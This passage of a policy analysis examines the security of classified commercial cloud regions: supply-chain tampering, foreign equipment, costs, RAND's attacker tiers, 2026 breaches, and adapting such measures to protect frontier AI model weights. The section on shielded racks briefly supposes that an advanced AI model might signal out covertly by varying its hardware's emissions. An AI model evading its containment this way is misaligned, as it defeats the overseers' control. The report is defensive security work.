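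The finished server then travels to the United States, often through several ports and warehouses. Anyone with a few hours of unsupervised access can open it, change the firmware or add a device, and close it again. Tamper-evident seals, vehicle tracking and guarded storage make this harder. ODNI's rules for materials used to build overseas SCIFs require similar precautions, but it isn't public whether agencies require them for servers going to a domestic cloud region.

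When equipment arrives, staff can compare its serial numbers with the manufacturer's records, weigh and X-ray it, and check its firmware. NIST's controls suggest inspecting a component if its packaging, specifications or factory has changed. Thiergart and colleagues also want operators to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, for instance by confirming that they reject unsigned code. These tests are worth doing, but they only establish that the security features work as advertised. Sampling would also probably miss a single altered unit in a shipment of thousands.

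Once a server is in the rack, outsiders have few chances to touch it, and the main risk is the cleared staff. But Guo and Tomlinson note that hardware in large AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly, so the site needs deliveries of spare parts for as long as it operates. An urgent replacement may get less scrutiny than the original equipment did, and a spy may be able to identify it more easily because the operator orders it for a particular site.

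### One shipment or every unit

Anonymous bulk purchasing is a good defense against a spy who wants to tamper with one customer's equipment. Suppose a cloud company buys 50,000 identical servers for all its regions and later picks 500 at random for a classified one. A spy who alters ten servers at the factory has only about a one-in-ten chance of getting at least one into the classified region. For a 95% chance, he would have to alter about 300, and the company might notice any one of them. These numbers are invented, but they show why it helps if the supplier doesn't know where each server will go. Ordering separately for a classified region loses this protection, because everyone who handles the order can tell which servers to target.

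Random selection doesn't protect against a flaw in every server, because all 500 will have it. The company can look for the flaw itself, or buy from more than one supplier so that a single flaw doesn't affect the whole region. Because every customer's servers have the flaw, another customer's engineers may also find it first. A state doesn't need to plant a flaw if it can find an accidental one and keep it secret. Researchers have found serious vulnerabilities of this kind in management controllers, including some that gave full remote access. Exploiting one seems to me a more likely route into a classified region than a secret chip, though an attacker would still need a way to reach the controller and get data out.

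American intelligence agencies have used both methods against other countries. A 2010 internal NSA document, which journalists published from Edward Snowden's files in 2014, describes employees intercepting servers and routers on their way to foreign targets, installing implants in them and sending them on. Cisco, whose routers appeared in the accompanying photographs, later offered to ship equipment for sensitive customers to unrelated addresses, a small-scale version of anonymous purchase. The clearest case of flaws built into a product line is Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the company in 1970 and sold weakened machines to foreign governments for decades.

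The evidence against China is much weaker. In October 2018 Bloomberg reported that Chinese spies had added tiny chips to motherboards from Supermicro, an American server company, and that the affected servers had reached Apple and Amazon. All three companies denied it. Apple repeated its denial in a letter to Congress, and the heads of Apple and AWS called on Bloomberg to retract the story, as Data Center Dynamics recounts. The Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt the companies. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer version in 2021, but nobody has publicly produced an altered board.

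I consider the Supermicro story unproven and probably wrong in its main details. The attack it describes is technically possible, and companies often have reasons to hide a breach, but Apple would have taken a serious risk by giving Congress a detailed false denial. Supermicro began moving manufacturing out of China anyway to reassure customers. There is no public case of a foreign state tampering with hardware for a classified cloud region, although the government would probably classify any case it found.

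### Chinese power, cooling and optical equipment

A data center needs transformers, switchgear, generators, batteries and cooling equipment, and China makes much of this equipment. In *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, the Coalition for a Prosperous America, an advocacy group for domestic manufacturers, calculates that China supplied 59% of US lithium-ion battery imports in 2025. Zhou's *US AI expansion hit by power shortages* gives a figure of over 40% for batteries, perhaps because it covers more types.

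The figures for transformers also seem to conflict. China's direct share of US transformer imports fell from 27% to 10%, according to the Coalition, but Zhou cites data from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that show imports of high-power transformers from China rising from fewer than 1,500 in 2022 to more than 8,000 in 2025. Both can be true, since total imports grew quickly and the figures may cover different kinds of transformer. None of these sources addresses classified regions specifically, but the operators of those regions buy in the same market.

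Most of this equipment never handles classified data, so the main danger is sabotage. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 study by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security. Gladstone claims that one attack costing as little as $20,000 could shut down a $2 billion data center for six months to a year, but it redacted the method, so outsiders can't check the claim. Gladstone also expects China to delay replacement parts in a crisis, which is plausible because many components already have waits of several years. An operator can prepare by keeping spare transformers and generators, and a second region far away protects customers if one site shuts down.

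Some equipment could also be used for spying. US officials are considering restricting Chinese products, including cooling fans and power meters, in federal facilities and critical infrastructure if they might secretly transmit data or allow remote access. The restrictions could apply even to equipment assembled outside China, according to a Reuters report relayed by The Yeshiva World's *Administration Weighs Ban on Chinese Data Center Equipment in Critical U.S. Infrastructure*. It is unclear whether a classified region in a company's own building would count as a federal facility.

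Optical transceivers are a more direct concern because the data passes through them. These small modules turn electrical signals into light for the fiber-optic cables between servers. Chinese companies supply 66% of the world market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft lobbies against potential ban on Chinese optical networking gear*. The largest is Zhongji Innolight, which the Pentagon put on its list of alleged Chinese military companies in June 2026. But Quinn points out in *China, the FCC, and the Logic of Transceivers* that the FCC's October component rule doesn't apply to the biggest Chinese transceiver makers because they aren't on the Covered List.

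The FCC has drafted a separate ban that would close this gap, but only for new models. Officials hope to publish it in 2026, according to *Trump administration drafts curbs on new Chinese data center components*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. Microsoft has lobbied against the ban, and an industry group that also opposes it warned that AI chips could sit unused for lack of transceivers. The administration has considered limiting the ban to the fastest models, which data centers are not expected to install until 2029.

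The shortage is a good reason to avoid a sudden industry-wide ban, but a weak reason to exempt classified regions, which need only a small share of the total supply. The American suppliers Coherent and Lumentum can't replace Chinese companies across the market, but they could probably supply the government first. Operators can also encrypt data before it reaches the transceiver, so that a compromised module carries only encrypted traffic, though it could still cut the connection.

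## What the regime costs

No itemized bill for a classified cloud region is known to be public. Companies construct the buildings and recover the money through their computing charges, so the price of a rented server includes walls, guards and clearances without listing them separately. An estimate has to start from contract values, military construction guidance and clearance fees, most of which concern offices and their staff. These suggest that guarding a large AI data center would cost a small fraction of what its chips cost, though delay could cost more than everything else combined.

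### What governments have agreed to pay

According to Silicon UK's *AWS ‘Secret Region’ Serves US Government Customers* (2017), the CIA's first cloud contract with Amazon was worth about $600 million. That is $60 million a year if the agency spent it evenly over ten years. The CIA wanted that cloud on its own premises, so the figure may exclude land, guards and part of the building. In 2019 the agency told industry that the multi-vendor successor could be worth tens of billions of dollars, but it doesn't publish what it has spent.

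The $9 billion usually cited for the Pentagon's joint cloud contract, JWCC, is the most the department may order from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle combined. Its orders had reached $2.7 billion in 2025, according to MeriTalk (2025), and MeriTalk later reported more than $3.9 billion. An order can include later years that the department may never pay for. Obligations, the sums the government has legally committed, are far lower. HigherGov's *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC)*, a page in a contract database, listed $354 million in obligations for the whole contract in June 2025. A year later, Federal Compass' *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC)* put Amazon's obligations alone at $370 million. Such databases may miss classified orders, so the true totals could be higher.

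A contract's headline value is a poor guide to spending, because the government may commit only a small part of it at first. The Air Force gave AWS a contract worth $581.3 million through 2028 but committed only $3.5 million at signing, according to ExecutiveBiz's *AWS Lands $581M Air Force Contract for Cloud One Support*. That contract isn't necessarily for classified work.

Only part of JWCC pays for classified regions. George Lamb, a Pentagon cloud official, said that about 50% of the $2.7 billion was for unclassified work, 30% for classified work and 10% for Top Secret. These percentages total only 90%, but they imply roughly $1.1 billion in Secret and Top Secret orders, spread over several years and up to four companies.

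DISA, which runs the contract, had planned to invite bids for a successor in early 2026. In August it was still preparing to do so, and it wanted to bring in companies beyond the current four (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon to solicit entrants for next giant cloud-service contract vehicle*). More bidders should lower prices, though new bidders will need accredited buildings before they can do classified work.

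The closest thing to a public price for an entire Top Secret cloud is probably Australia's. In 2024 its government said it would invest at least A$2 billion (about US$1.3 billion) over a decade in a Top Secret cloud that AWS is building with three data centers. That sum covers computing as well as security.

### The price of a classified server

Comparing prices for the same server in a Top Secret region and a commercial one would show the security premium most directly. AWS does publish prices for GovCloud, its unclassified government region, where it has charged about a quarter more for a common mid-sized server than in its commercial region in Virginia. GovCloud has no air gap and its staff don't need clearances, so the premium in a classified region is probably larger.

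Even a full set of classified list prices would not show what the regime costs, because large customers don't pay them. The Department of the Navy (2026) expects significant discounts from pooling its JWCC orders. In June 2026 AWS offered US intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits, according to Defense One's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (2026). A premium over commercial prices would also have causes other than security. A classified region has fewer customers than a commercial one, so each has to cover a larger share of the fixed costs, and an agency with few alternatives can't bargain as hard.

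### Building to the SCIF standard

Area Development puts the cost of a SCIF at $350 to $1,000 per square foot. Industry estimates for a finished commercial data center are similar, at roughly $600 to $1,100. Most SCIFs are offices, whereas the data center price includes generators, switchgear and cooling, so building a data center to the SCIF standard would add to that price.

The best public estimate of the extra cost is the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012). It formally expired in 2014, but it separates the SCIF premium from the cost of the underlying building. A planner starts with the price per square foot of an ordinary administrative building and adds a percentage for each feature of the SCIF. For one of at least 50,000 square feet in the United States, the additions come to:

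| Extra cost, as a share of the ordinary office price | Without radio shielding | With radio shielding |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 70% | 140% |
| Security during construction | 80–120% | 90–130% |
| Total | 150–190% | 230–270% |

In the Corps' example, adding a 7,500-square-foot SCIF to a $7 million brigade headquarters costs about $1.5 million for construction and slightly more, about $1.7 million, for security during construction.

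These percentages probably overstate the premium for an AI campus. The Corps charges less per square foot for larger SCIFs, presumably because they have less wall per square foot of floor. But its largest category begins at 50,000 square feet, and a campus can have millions. The figure without shielding also includes sound protection, which a hall where nobody discusses secrets may not need.

The standard prices in the Department of Defense's *DoD Facilities Pricing Guide* (2026) exclude alarm installation, electronic security systems, cybersecurity, and antiterrorism protection beyond the minimum. A planner who starts from those prices has to add these items separately.

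A region for Secret data could be cheaper, because the Department of Defense's *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023) requires a SCIF only for SCI.

Owners may also have to pay for retrofits, because a stricter SCIF standard is still coming. Area Development warned in early 2025 that stricter radio-frequency rules could force some owners to strip SCIFs back to the shell, and Holland & Knight expected significant effects on landlords and developers. Emptying a hall full of AI servers would cost far more than emptying an office, so a company building such a hall now has good reason to install shielding from the start.

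### Clearances and cleared engineers

Background investigations are cheap. For the fiscal year that began in October 2026, DCSA (2025) charges defense agencies $6,240 for the investigation and adjudication required for a Top Secret clearance, and $735 for Secret. Continuous vetting costs $94.80 per person a year. The Pentagon usually pays for its contractors' investigations, so a cloud company may not pay these charges.

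Waiting for a clearance costs much more than the investigation. *What Sponsoring a Clearance Actually Costs a Company*, a guide on a job board for cleared workers, lists the wait among an employer's main expenses, along with the fixed overhead of running a cleared facility. A first Top Secret clearance takes 243 days on average. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year in pay and benefits and can do no useful work while waiting, the delay costs about $133,000, or 21 times the cost of the investigation. A company can reduce this cost by giving new hires unclassified work or by recruiting them while the building is still under construction.

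An employer can also hire people who already have clearances, but it will probably have to pay them more. This premium is hard to measure. Many cleared jobs are near Washington, where pay is high anyway, and cleared workers may differ from others in experience and skills. A simple comparison of average salaries would count any effects of these differences as part of the premium.

### Amazon's $50 billion plan

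Amazon announced its largest commitment to government computing so far on November 24, 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon announces $50B investment to expand AI and supercomputing capabilities* (2025). The company plans to invest up to $50 billion and add nearly 1.3 gigawatts across its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions, with construction starting in 2026. This works out to about $38 billion per gigawatt.

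Commercial AI campuses appear to cost more. OpenAI and its partners planned to spend $500 billion on Stargate for 10 gigawatts, or $50 billion per gigawatt. In August 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, including about $35 billion for Nvidia.

Amazon's government capacity therefore looks about a quarter cheaper than Stargate's. Security measures don't lower costs, so something else must explain the gap. Amazon's own Trainium chips may account for much of it. If half of the $35 billion in chips came from Amazon at a 30% discount, the savings would exceed $5 billion per gigawatt, enough to mask the cost of a very expensive security program. Some of the capacity will also be in unclassified GovCloud, and companies may count different equipment in their totals or measure gigawatts differently. The comparison therefore can't show, even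 roughly, how much security adds to the cost.

### A one-gigawatt example

The estimates below are for a hypothetical one-gigawatt AI campus that would cost $50 billion without classified-grade security, made up of $35 billion for chips and servers and $15 billion for buildings, power and cooling. They use round assumptions and cover five years of operation.

| Item | Low | High | Main assumptions |
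|---|---|---|---|
| Shell and construction security | $0.9 billion | $4.3 billion | 2–4 million square feet; ordinary office price of $300–400 per square foot; Army Corps additions of 150–270% |
| Guards | $0.05 billion | $0.2 billion | 100–300 extra guards at $100,000–150,000 a year |
| Cleared staff | $0.05 billion | $1.6 billion | 500–2,000 people at $200,000–300,000 a year; wage premium of 10–40%; in the high case, everyone also waits 243 days on full pay |
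| Delay | $0.3 billion | $16.5 billion | 3–18 months; chips not yet bought in the low case, installed and idle in the high case |

Excluding the cost of delay, the regime would cost between $1 billion and $6.1 billion, or 2% to 12% of the cost of the campus. Most of that is construction. A post staffed around the clock needs about five guards, so 300 guards would fill only 60 posts. Over five years, they would cost less than 1% as much as the chips. Background investigations for all 2,000 staff would cost about $12 million.

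The estimated cost of delay ranges widely because it depends on when the chips arrive. At 8% interest, an empty $15 billion campus costs $100 million a month. Once the chips are installed, interest on the full $50 billion is about $333 million a month. The chips also lose about $583 million in value each month, if their value falls evenly to zero over five years. Interest and depreciation together come to roughly $30 million a day.

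A company should therefore get the building accredited before it takes delivery of the chips. Some idle time would remain, because the computer systems need their own authorization. With every chip installed, a wait of 64 days, DCSA's average for contractors' systems, would cost about $1.9 billion, which is more than the high estimate for cleared staff over five years. Opening the campus one hall at a time would reduce the loss if officials were willing to authorize it in stages.

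The table omits some costs that could be large. One is failed hardware, which operators of classified regions often can't return to the manufacturer. If 2% of the $35 billion in equipment failed each year and the company got no refunds, replacements would cost $700 million a year, more than the guards and cleared staff combined. A warranty that doesn't require returns would avoid much of this expense. The table also omits the extra labor for two-person work, the slower arrival of software and patches, and the burden on AI research.

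Some of these losses are hard to measure in money. A year's delay could mean that a frontier AI developer starts with chips a generation behind a competitor's, and interest payments don't capture the value of that lead. Higher pay can't quickly produce more people who have both a Top Secret clearance and experience with large AI clusters, so if several companies built such campuses at once, they would mostly be hiring from one another. DCSA charges only 8% more for priority Top Secret investigations than for standard ones, but its queue of pending cases has been growing. Constantin, writing about CoreWeave's plan for a classified AI cloud, also identifies clearance as the main constraint, ahead of chips.

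## How much protection it gives against foreign states

A foreign intelligence service can attack a classified region in many ways, and the defenses are much stronger against some than others. The best public yardstick comes from a RAND (2024) study of a different problem, the theft of AI model weights. RAND, an American research organization, interviewed 32 experts for the study, including six government specialists in information security.

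### Five ranks of attacker

RAND sorts attacks into five categories of "operational capacity" (OC), based on the resources behind them, and pairs each category with a security level (SL) meant to stop those attacks.

| Attack | Who carries it out | Security level | Independent layers of defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers who attack at random | SL1 | Not specified |
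| OC2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | SL2 | Not specified |
| OC3 | Major criminal groups, terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 | 2 |
| OC4 | Leading state hackers on standard operations, of which the top states can run over 100 a year | SL4 | 4 |
| OC5 | The most capable states, on the handful of operations they care about most | SL5 | 8 |

The categories describe operations, so one country's operations can fall into two of them. China's routine spying on an American company would be OC4, but an all-out Chinese effort to get into a single building would be OC5. A Top Secret region that serves several intelligence agencies is an obvious target for an OC5 operation.

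The top states differ from other attackers partly in how many zero-days they hold, which are software flaws the maker doesn't yet know about. Monitoring software and a few extra layers of defense may stop an attacker who has two zero-days, but an attacker with 50 can break the monitoring software as well. RAND also warns against judging a defense by what it would cost to beat, because a state that has already paid for its tools and staff can reuse them on the next target for much less.

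RAND claims less for its highest level, SL5, than for the others. It says systems at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the matching attacks, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them. The experts also disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

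### Where a classified region fits

Each security level has a list of measures. Some apply only to AI models, so nobody could formally rate a classified region, but many of the others can be compared with what is publicly known about these regions.

| Measure and level | Classified regions | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Completely isolated network (SL5) | No internet connection, but customers connect over large government networks | Partly |
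| Hardware limits on how fast data can leave (SL4) | Diodes and guards control the direction and content of transfers; any speed limits are not public | Unknown |
| No unauthorized devices near the machines (SL4) | SCIF rules keep out phones and unapproved transmitters | Yes, in a SCIF |
| Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret/SCI (SL5) | Required in Top Secret regions, but not in Secret ones | Top Secret only |
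| Supervised access for everyone (SL5) | Providers don't describe their rules for two-person work | Unknown |
| Advanced insider-threat program, with occasional tests of employees' integrity (SL4) | Clearances and continuous vetting; any integrity tests are not public | Probably in part |
| Defenses against signal leakage, basic (SL4) and advanced (SL5) | A specialist reviews each SCIF, but some have no shielding | Basic, probably |
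| Audited hardware (SL4), only from extremely reliable sources (SL5) | Largely the same chips and servers as commercial regions | Probably not |
| Software only from internal teams or extremely reliable sources (SL5) | The provider's own code, plus products from outside vendors | Partly |
| Security before availability (SL5) | Outside developers can't log in, even during an outage | Largely |

On this evidence, a Top Secret region is probably near SL4. It has several features of SL5, but its hardware may fall short even of SL4. A Secret region is probably a little weaker. Both estimates are rough because many details are secret, and the regions may well have undisclosed defenses.

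Accreditation for Top Secret/SCI is one of 17 measures that RAND adds at SL5, on top of everything in the four levels below, so accreditation alone does not meet SL5. The others include formal verification of key hardware (a mathematical proof that it does what its design specifies) and a search for zero-days in the operator's own systems.

RAND states that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community. Its list leaves out anything that needs novel research, but several of the measures had yet to be developed in 2024. Part of the difficulty was that AI companies have to serve customers over the internet while protecting the weights. A classified region doesn't have that problem, but its operator buys processors in the same market as everyone else, so it can't easily meet the hardware requirements either.

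### What a clean record proves

The first classified commercial region opened in 2014, and no breach of one is publicly known. This is consistent with more than a decade of success against the world's best spies, but doesn't prove it.

The lack of publicly known breaches of classified cloud regions is weak evidence that they are secure, because a breach would probably be classified too. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The experts could only know of attacks that someone had detected, and skilled intruders often go undetected for years.

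The lack of publicly reported breaches is only weak evidence that foreign states haven't got into these regions. If you start out thinking there is a 50% chance that a foreign state has breached one, and a one in ten chance that the public would hear about it, hearing nothing should lower your estimate to about 47%. If the public would hear about half of such breaches, your estimate should fall to 33%. For a quiet theft by a foreign state, the chance of the public hearing is probably closer to one in ten, since the thief has no reason to publish and the victim has good reasons not to. The CIA learned of Joshua Schulte's theft only because WikiLeaks published the material.

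### The breaches of November 2026

Several breaches of less protected government systems became public in November 2026, and they allow a rough comparison.

One breach affected a system that looks for intelligence in public material such as social media and commercial satellite images. It hit the CIA, ODNI and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, according to The New York Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026). The hackers are believed to have used Artex, an AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer released earlier in the year. Investigators suspected China but had not confirmed its involvement. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that no classified material was at risk, and a source in DiMolfetta's *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (2026) also said the breach had not affected classified systems.

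The other breach is more relevant because it involved a cloud. Cloud One is the Air Force's shared platform for running its applications on services from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. On November 27, Reuters reported that intruders had used a software flaw to reach the control plane, the system administrators use to create, change and delete everything else on a cloud (*Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*). Staff discovered the intrusion during an upgrade. Reuters could not establish who the hackers were, how far they got or whether they took any data.

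The response led the Air Force to pause moving more applications to the platform. It also prevented Air Force staff from updating the applications already there, just as companies were disclosing a new batch of serious software flaws.

It isn't publicly known which impact levels the hackers reached. Cloud One covers IL2 to IL6 on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds and IL2 to IL5 on Google's and Oracle's, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Software Ecosystem*. IL6 is the level for Secret data, and Cloud One has been able to run Secret work since May 2021, according to a memo by Knausenberger (2021), then the department's chief information officer. In ABC News' *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026), an anonymous source called the breach a minor nuisance and said it had not affected any classified systems. If that is right, the hackers stayed at IL5 or below.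 But one of Reuters' sources called the breach "a big deal", and the Air Force would not comment.

Nothing in these reports suggests that anyone broke into an Amazon or Microsoft classified region. The Air Force and its contractors run Cloud One on top of the companies' services, and the flaw may have been in the part they manage. This makes little difference to the safety of the data, because someone who controls a customer's administrator tools can copy the customer's files however well the building is protected. The Secret environments should have a separate control plane on the other side of the air gap. If the hackers did not reach those environments, that would explain why.

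All the reassurance about classified systems comes from officials or unnamed people familiar with the incidents. The agencies know more than anyone else, but they have an interest in playing down the damage and may not yet know how bad it is. Cloud One's leaders have been too confident before. In 2023 they claimed a "100% success rate" against attempted intrusions, which IBTimes UK's *US Air Force's Cloud One Reportedly Hacked* puts at about 10 million a year. A defender can count only the attempts it detects, so that rate leaves out any intrusions that went unnoticed.

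The pattern is still mildly encouraging. Hackers got into at least two unclassified or mixed systems, and no report describes them crossing into a classified one. That is what one would expect if air gaps work, but also if the government disclosed only the breaches of unclassified systems.

### Independent testing

The best substitute for the missing record would be realistic attacks by testers who work for neither the cloud company nor the agency that approved the system. The Pentagon has an office for this kind of work, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which reports to Congress each year on how military systems perform under realistic conditions.

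In the early 2020s, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) warned in its annual reports that the Defense Department was putting classified data in commercial clouds under contracts that did not let it independently test the infrastructure the companies owned. Military testers could attack the department's own applications, but not the companies' underlying systems. Those systems include the control plane and the hypervisor, which keeps different customers' virtual machines apart on the same server. A serious flaw in either could expose many customers at once.

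Congress addressed the problem in December 2022, when it passed a defense authorization act directing the Pentagon to require that new contracts for classified cloud services allow independent, realistic test attacks on this infrastructure. The Pentagon also had to explain how it would amend existing contracts. It is unclear how much testing has followed. Testing a live region is risky, because a test that goes wrong could interrupt the work of every agency that uses it. DOT&E also has fewer people for the job, since Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office in May 2025 to about 45 people, roughly half its previous size.

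The companies and DISA do their own assessments, which may be thorough, but neither side has much to gain from a bad result, because the companies want to sell the service and DISA wants to use it. Even at SL3, RAND goes further and calls for an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code. Publishing the date and scope of each independent test, without the findings, would give the public a good deal of information with little benefit to attackers.

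### What layers of defense can and can't do

Classified regions use several layers of defense, so an attacker who gets through one still faces the next. Suppose a region has four layers, and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all four fail together once in 10,000 attempts (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Some of these layers don't stop an insider. A cleared administrator can already enter the site, log in and use the isolated network, so only the last layer, perhaps the monitoring of large file transfers, could stop him. His chance of success is one in ten, a thousand times the outsider's.

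A state's chance of success also grows with repeated attempts. If each remote attack has a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding, a state that tries 100 times a year has about a 1% chance of succeeding at least once in that year. If each recruited insider has a one in ten chance, a state that recruits ten over the years has a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. A region that is very secure against remote hackers can therefore still lose its data through insiders recruited over several years.

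The assumption that layers fail independently is the weakest part of the calculation. If the same administrators manage the firewall, the access rights and the logs, one corrupt administrator can defeat all three. A back door in a server's firmware can similarly bypass all the security software on the machine. If one attempt in 100 exploits such a shared weakness, the overall chance of success rises from one in 10,000 to about one in 100. Going from four layers to the eight that RAND wants at SL5 would then barely help, because the shared weakness would account for almost all the remaining risk. Operators would do better to remove the shared weakness, for instance by having a separate team with its own accounts and suppliers run the monitoring.

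These numbers are invented, and nobody has published real failure rates for a classified region. But they are a reason to be skeptical when a company advertises how many layers of security it has without explaining what those layers share.

### Is this the upper bound?

Classified regions are probably the most secure data centers that commercial cloud companies have shown they can run. They are not necessarily the limit of how well anyone can protect a data center, since the US government guards some other things more heavily.

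Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. Heavily armed guards are stationed at Pantex in Texas, where the United States assembles and dismantles warheads, and at Y-12 in Tennessee, which stores highly enriched uranium. The guards train in mock battles against teams playing attackers. Sensors cover the fences around the most sensitive areas, and nobody may be alone with a weapon. Employees in the most sensitive jobs have regular medical and psychological reviews and random drug tests. By comparison, the published US minimum for a SCIF is an alarm and guards who arrive within five or 15 minutes, so an armed group that could overrun a data center would probably fail at Pantex.

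Even these sites sometimes fail badly. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at Y-12 and reached the outer wall of the uranium storage building before a guard confronted them. Some cameras were broken, and guards had become used to false alarms. Heavy guarding also protects data much less than it protects uranium. In 2006, police on a drug raid in New Mexico found classified documents that a contract worker had taken home from Los Alamos National Laboratory.

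Cryptographic keys are a closer comparison, because they too are information that a thief can copy. The government's rules for Top Secret keys require two-person integrity. Such rules became stricter after the 1985 arrest of John Walker, a Navy communications specialist who had sold keys to the Soviet Union for about 17 years. Modern tamper-resistant devices can also store a key and encrypt messages with it without revealing it, even to the people in charge of the device.

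A cloud region can't copy all of this. A key is tiny and does one job, whereas a region has to let thousands of people read, change and combine large amounts of data, often with software they wrote themselves. But some of the difference is a choice. A company could put an armed response force inside the fence or require two people for every visit to a server hall. The cost estimates in the previous section suggest that guards are cheap compared with the equipment they protect. Classified regions show what the government has been willing to require for its own secrets, not the most that a determined government and company could achieve.

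### Which attacks become harder

The regime makes ordinary remote hacking much harder. Most intrusions begin with a flaw in an internet-connected system or a password stolen through a phishing email, and neither gets an outsider directly into a region that has no link to the internet. Criminals will mostly look for easier targets, and even a capable state first has to find a way onto a classified network. Stealing very large files over the network is also much harder, because the thief needs a way to get data out as well as a way in. The regime also largely removes the risk of a foreign government pressuring staff who live under its control.

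Several other attacks become only somewhat harder. Malware can still arrive on a USB drive or through a customer's badly protected network, as it has in other isolated systems. Vetting screens out some potential traitors and logs help catch others, but neither stops everyone. A spy has to get close to the building to pick up stray signals, and success may then depend on whether the building has shielding. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how feasible such attacks are. Planting a device is harder in a guarded building that bans personal electronics, but the device can be cheap and easy to miss. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer.

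The regime offers little protection against an attack that comes in through a trusted route. A flaw that a state has planted in every unit of a processor model will come in with the hardware, and a malicious update with a valid signature will probably pass the filters. The air gap may still stop the attacker from getting data out, so the main danger from these attacks is sabotage. The regime also cannot do much about an authorized reader who remembers what they have seen, or a state willing to use force against the building or its power supply.

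## Using the same measures to protect frontier AI models from theft

Model weights are far too large to memorize or write down, so guards, air gaps and limits on outgoing data should protect them better than they protect most government secrets. AI developers also have their own reason to want this protection, since a foreign state that steals the weights gets almost for free what they spent enormous sums to develop.

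Developers are starting with much weaker security than a classified region has. In a talk titled *Security*, Lisa Thiergart, who directs an effort to write a security standard for AI companies, said that researchers sometimes still kept model weights on their own machines, including laptops. She expected companies to do this less and keep the weights in data centers.

### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

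Thiergart's group, the SL5 Task Force, published version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026, probably the most detailed public plan for bringing classified-grade protection to AI companies. The task force is a nonprofit effort whose team includes the chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, according to IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, contributed to the draft, though they don't necessarily endorse all of it.

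SL5 is RAND's highest security level. Thiergart and colleagues plan defenses against an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's existing infrastructure and access. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 therefore covers only the measures that take years to prepare, mainly buildings, chips and staff vetting.

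The system runs on an air-gapped network, which can link several data centers and offices over encrypted lines. Each line has two encryptors from different manufacturers in series, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. The network contains "Weight Enclaves", isolated groups of machines that hold the weights of the most sensitive models. Those models are trained, run and closely inspected inside an enclave. An enclave must be in a single facility and run only tested and signed code, and hardware limits how fast data can leave it.

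A researcher trying a new training method would write the code on the wider network and test it there on a less sensitive model. To use it on the most sensitive model, she would send the code for testing and signing. The enclave would then run it and return a summary of the results. She could not type commands inside the enclave or fix bugs there as they appeared, although much AI research is done that way today.

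All the network's equipment and terminals must be in "Red Zones", rooms built to a subset of ICD 705. The subset depends on whether the company wants to stop only the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also sabotage and the theft of research ideas. The draft is stricter than the government's rules in places. For example, SCIF rules require a sealed or alarmed cable only for unencrypted traffic leaving the room, but the draft requires one for traffic from an enclave even when it is encrypted. Every Red Zone also needs radio shielding, which some accredited SCIFs lack.

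Servers in an enclave also go in shielded racks, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, across frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. Without this shielding, a foreign state might pick up the signals, or an advanced AI model might learn to send messages by varying its hardware's emissions. The paper leaves open whether the racks need the full 100 decibels, and a lower figure may well be enough inside a room that is already shielded.

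Nobody may be alone in a Red Zone, and only people at the highest of five vetting levels may enter without an escort. Two people, at least one of them from this top level, must approve work on the weights. These rules suit a server hall but would be very awkward in an office. Since every terminal is in a Red Zone, a company with 1,000 researchers on the network would have to vet them all to the top level or assign escorts to those below it. A later version will probably need a lighter rule for offices.

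### What a company has to replace

An AI company can copy the construction of a classified region's building, but it can't appoint a government official to accredit it. Under the draft, the company's chief security officer or site security manager accredits the building instead. If that person found a serious fault, they would have to tell their own employer to leave billions of dollars of chips idle while builders fixed it. Thiergart and colleagues list whether this self-certification gives meaningful assurance as an open question. An outside inspector who could refuse approval would solve part of the problem, even without government involvement.

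Vetting is harder to replace. Employees fill in a "Private SF-86", modeled on the government's questionnaire for security clearances, and at the top two levels investigators also interview them and their references. At the highest level, the company repeats the screening every 13 months. But it can use only records a private employer may lawfully see, so it can't search intelligence files for an applicant's contacts with foreign spies. Privacy laws in California, where several leading AI developers are based, may also restrict how closely it can monitor staff.

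Private vetting has less legal force too. Lying on the government's form is a federal crime, while the usual penalty for lying on a company's form is losing the job. Federal law also bars most private employers from using polygraphs, though this matters little because polygraphs work poorly. Stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government still carries a sentence of up to 15 years in prison.

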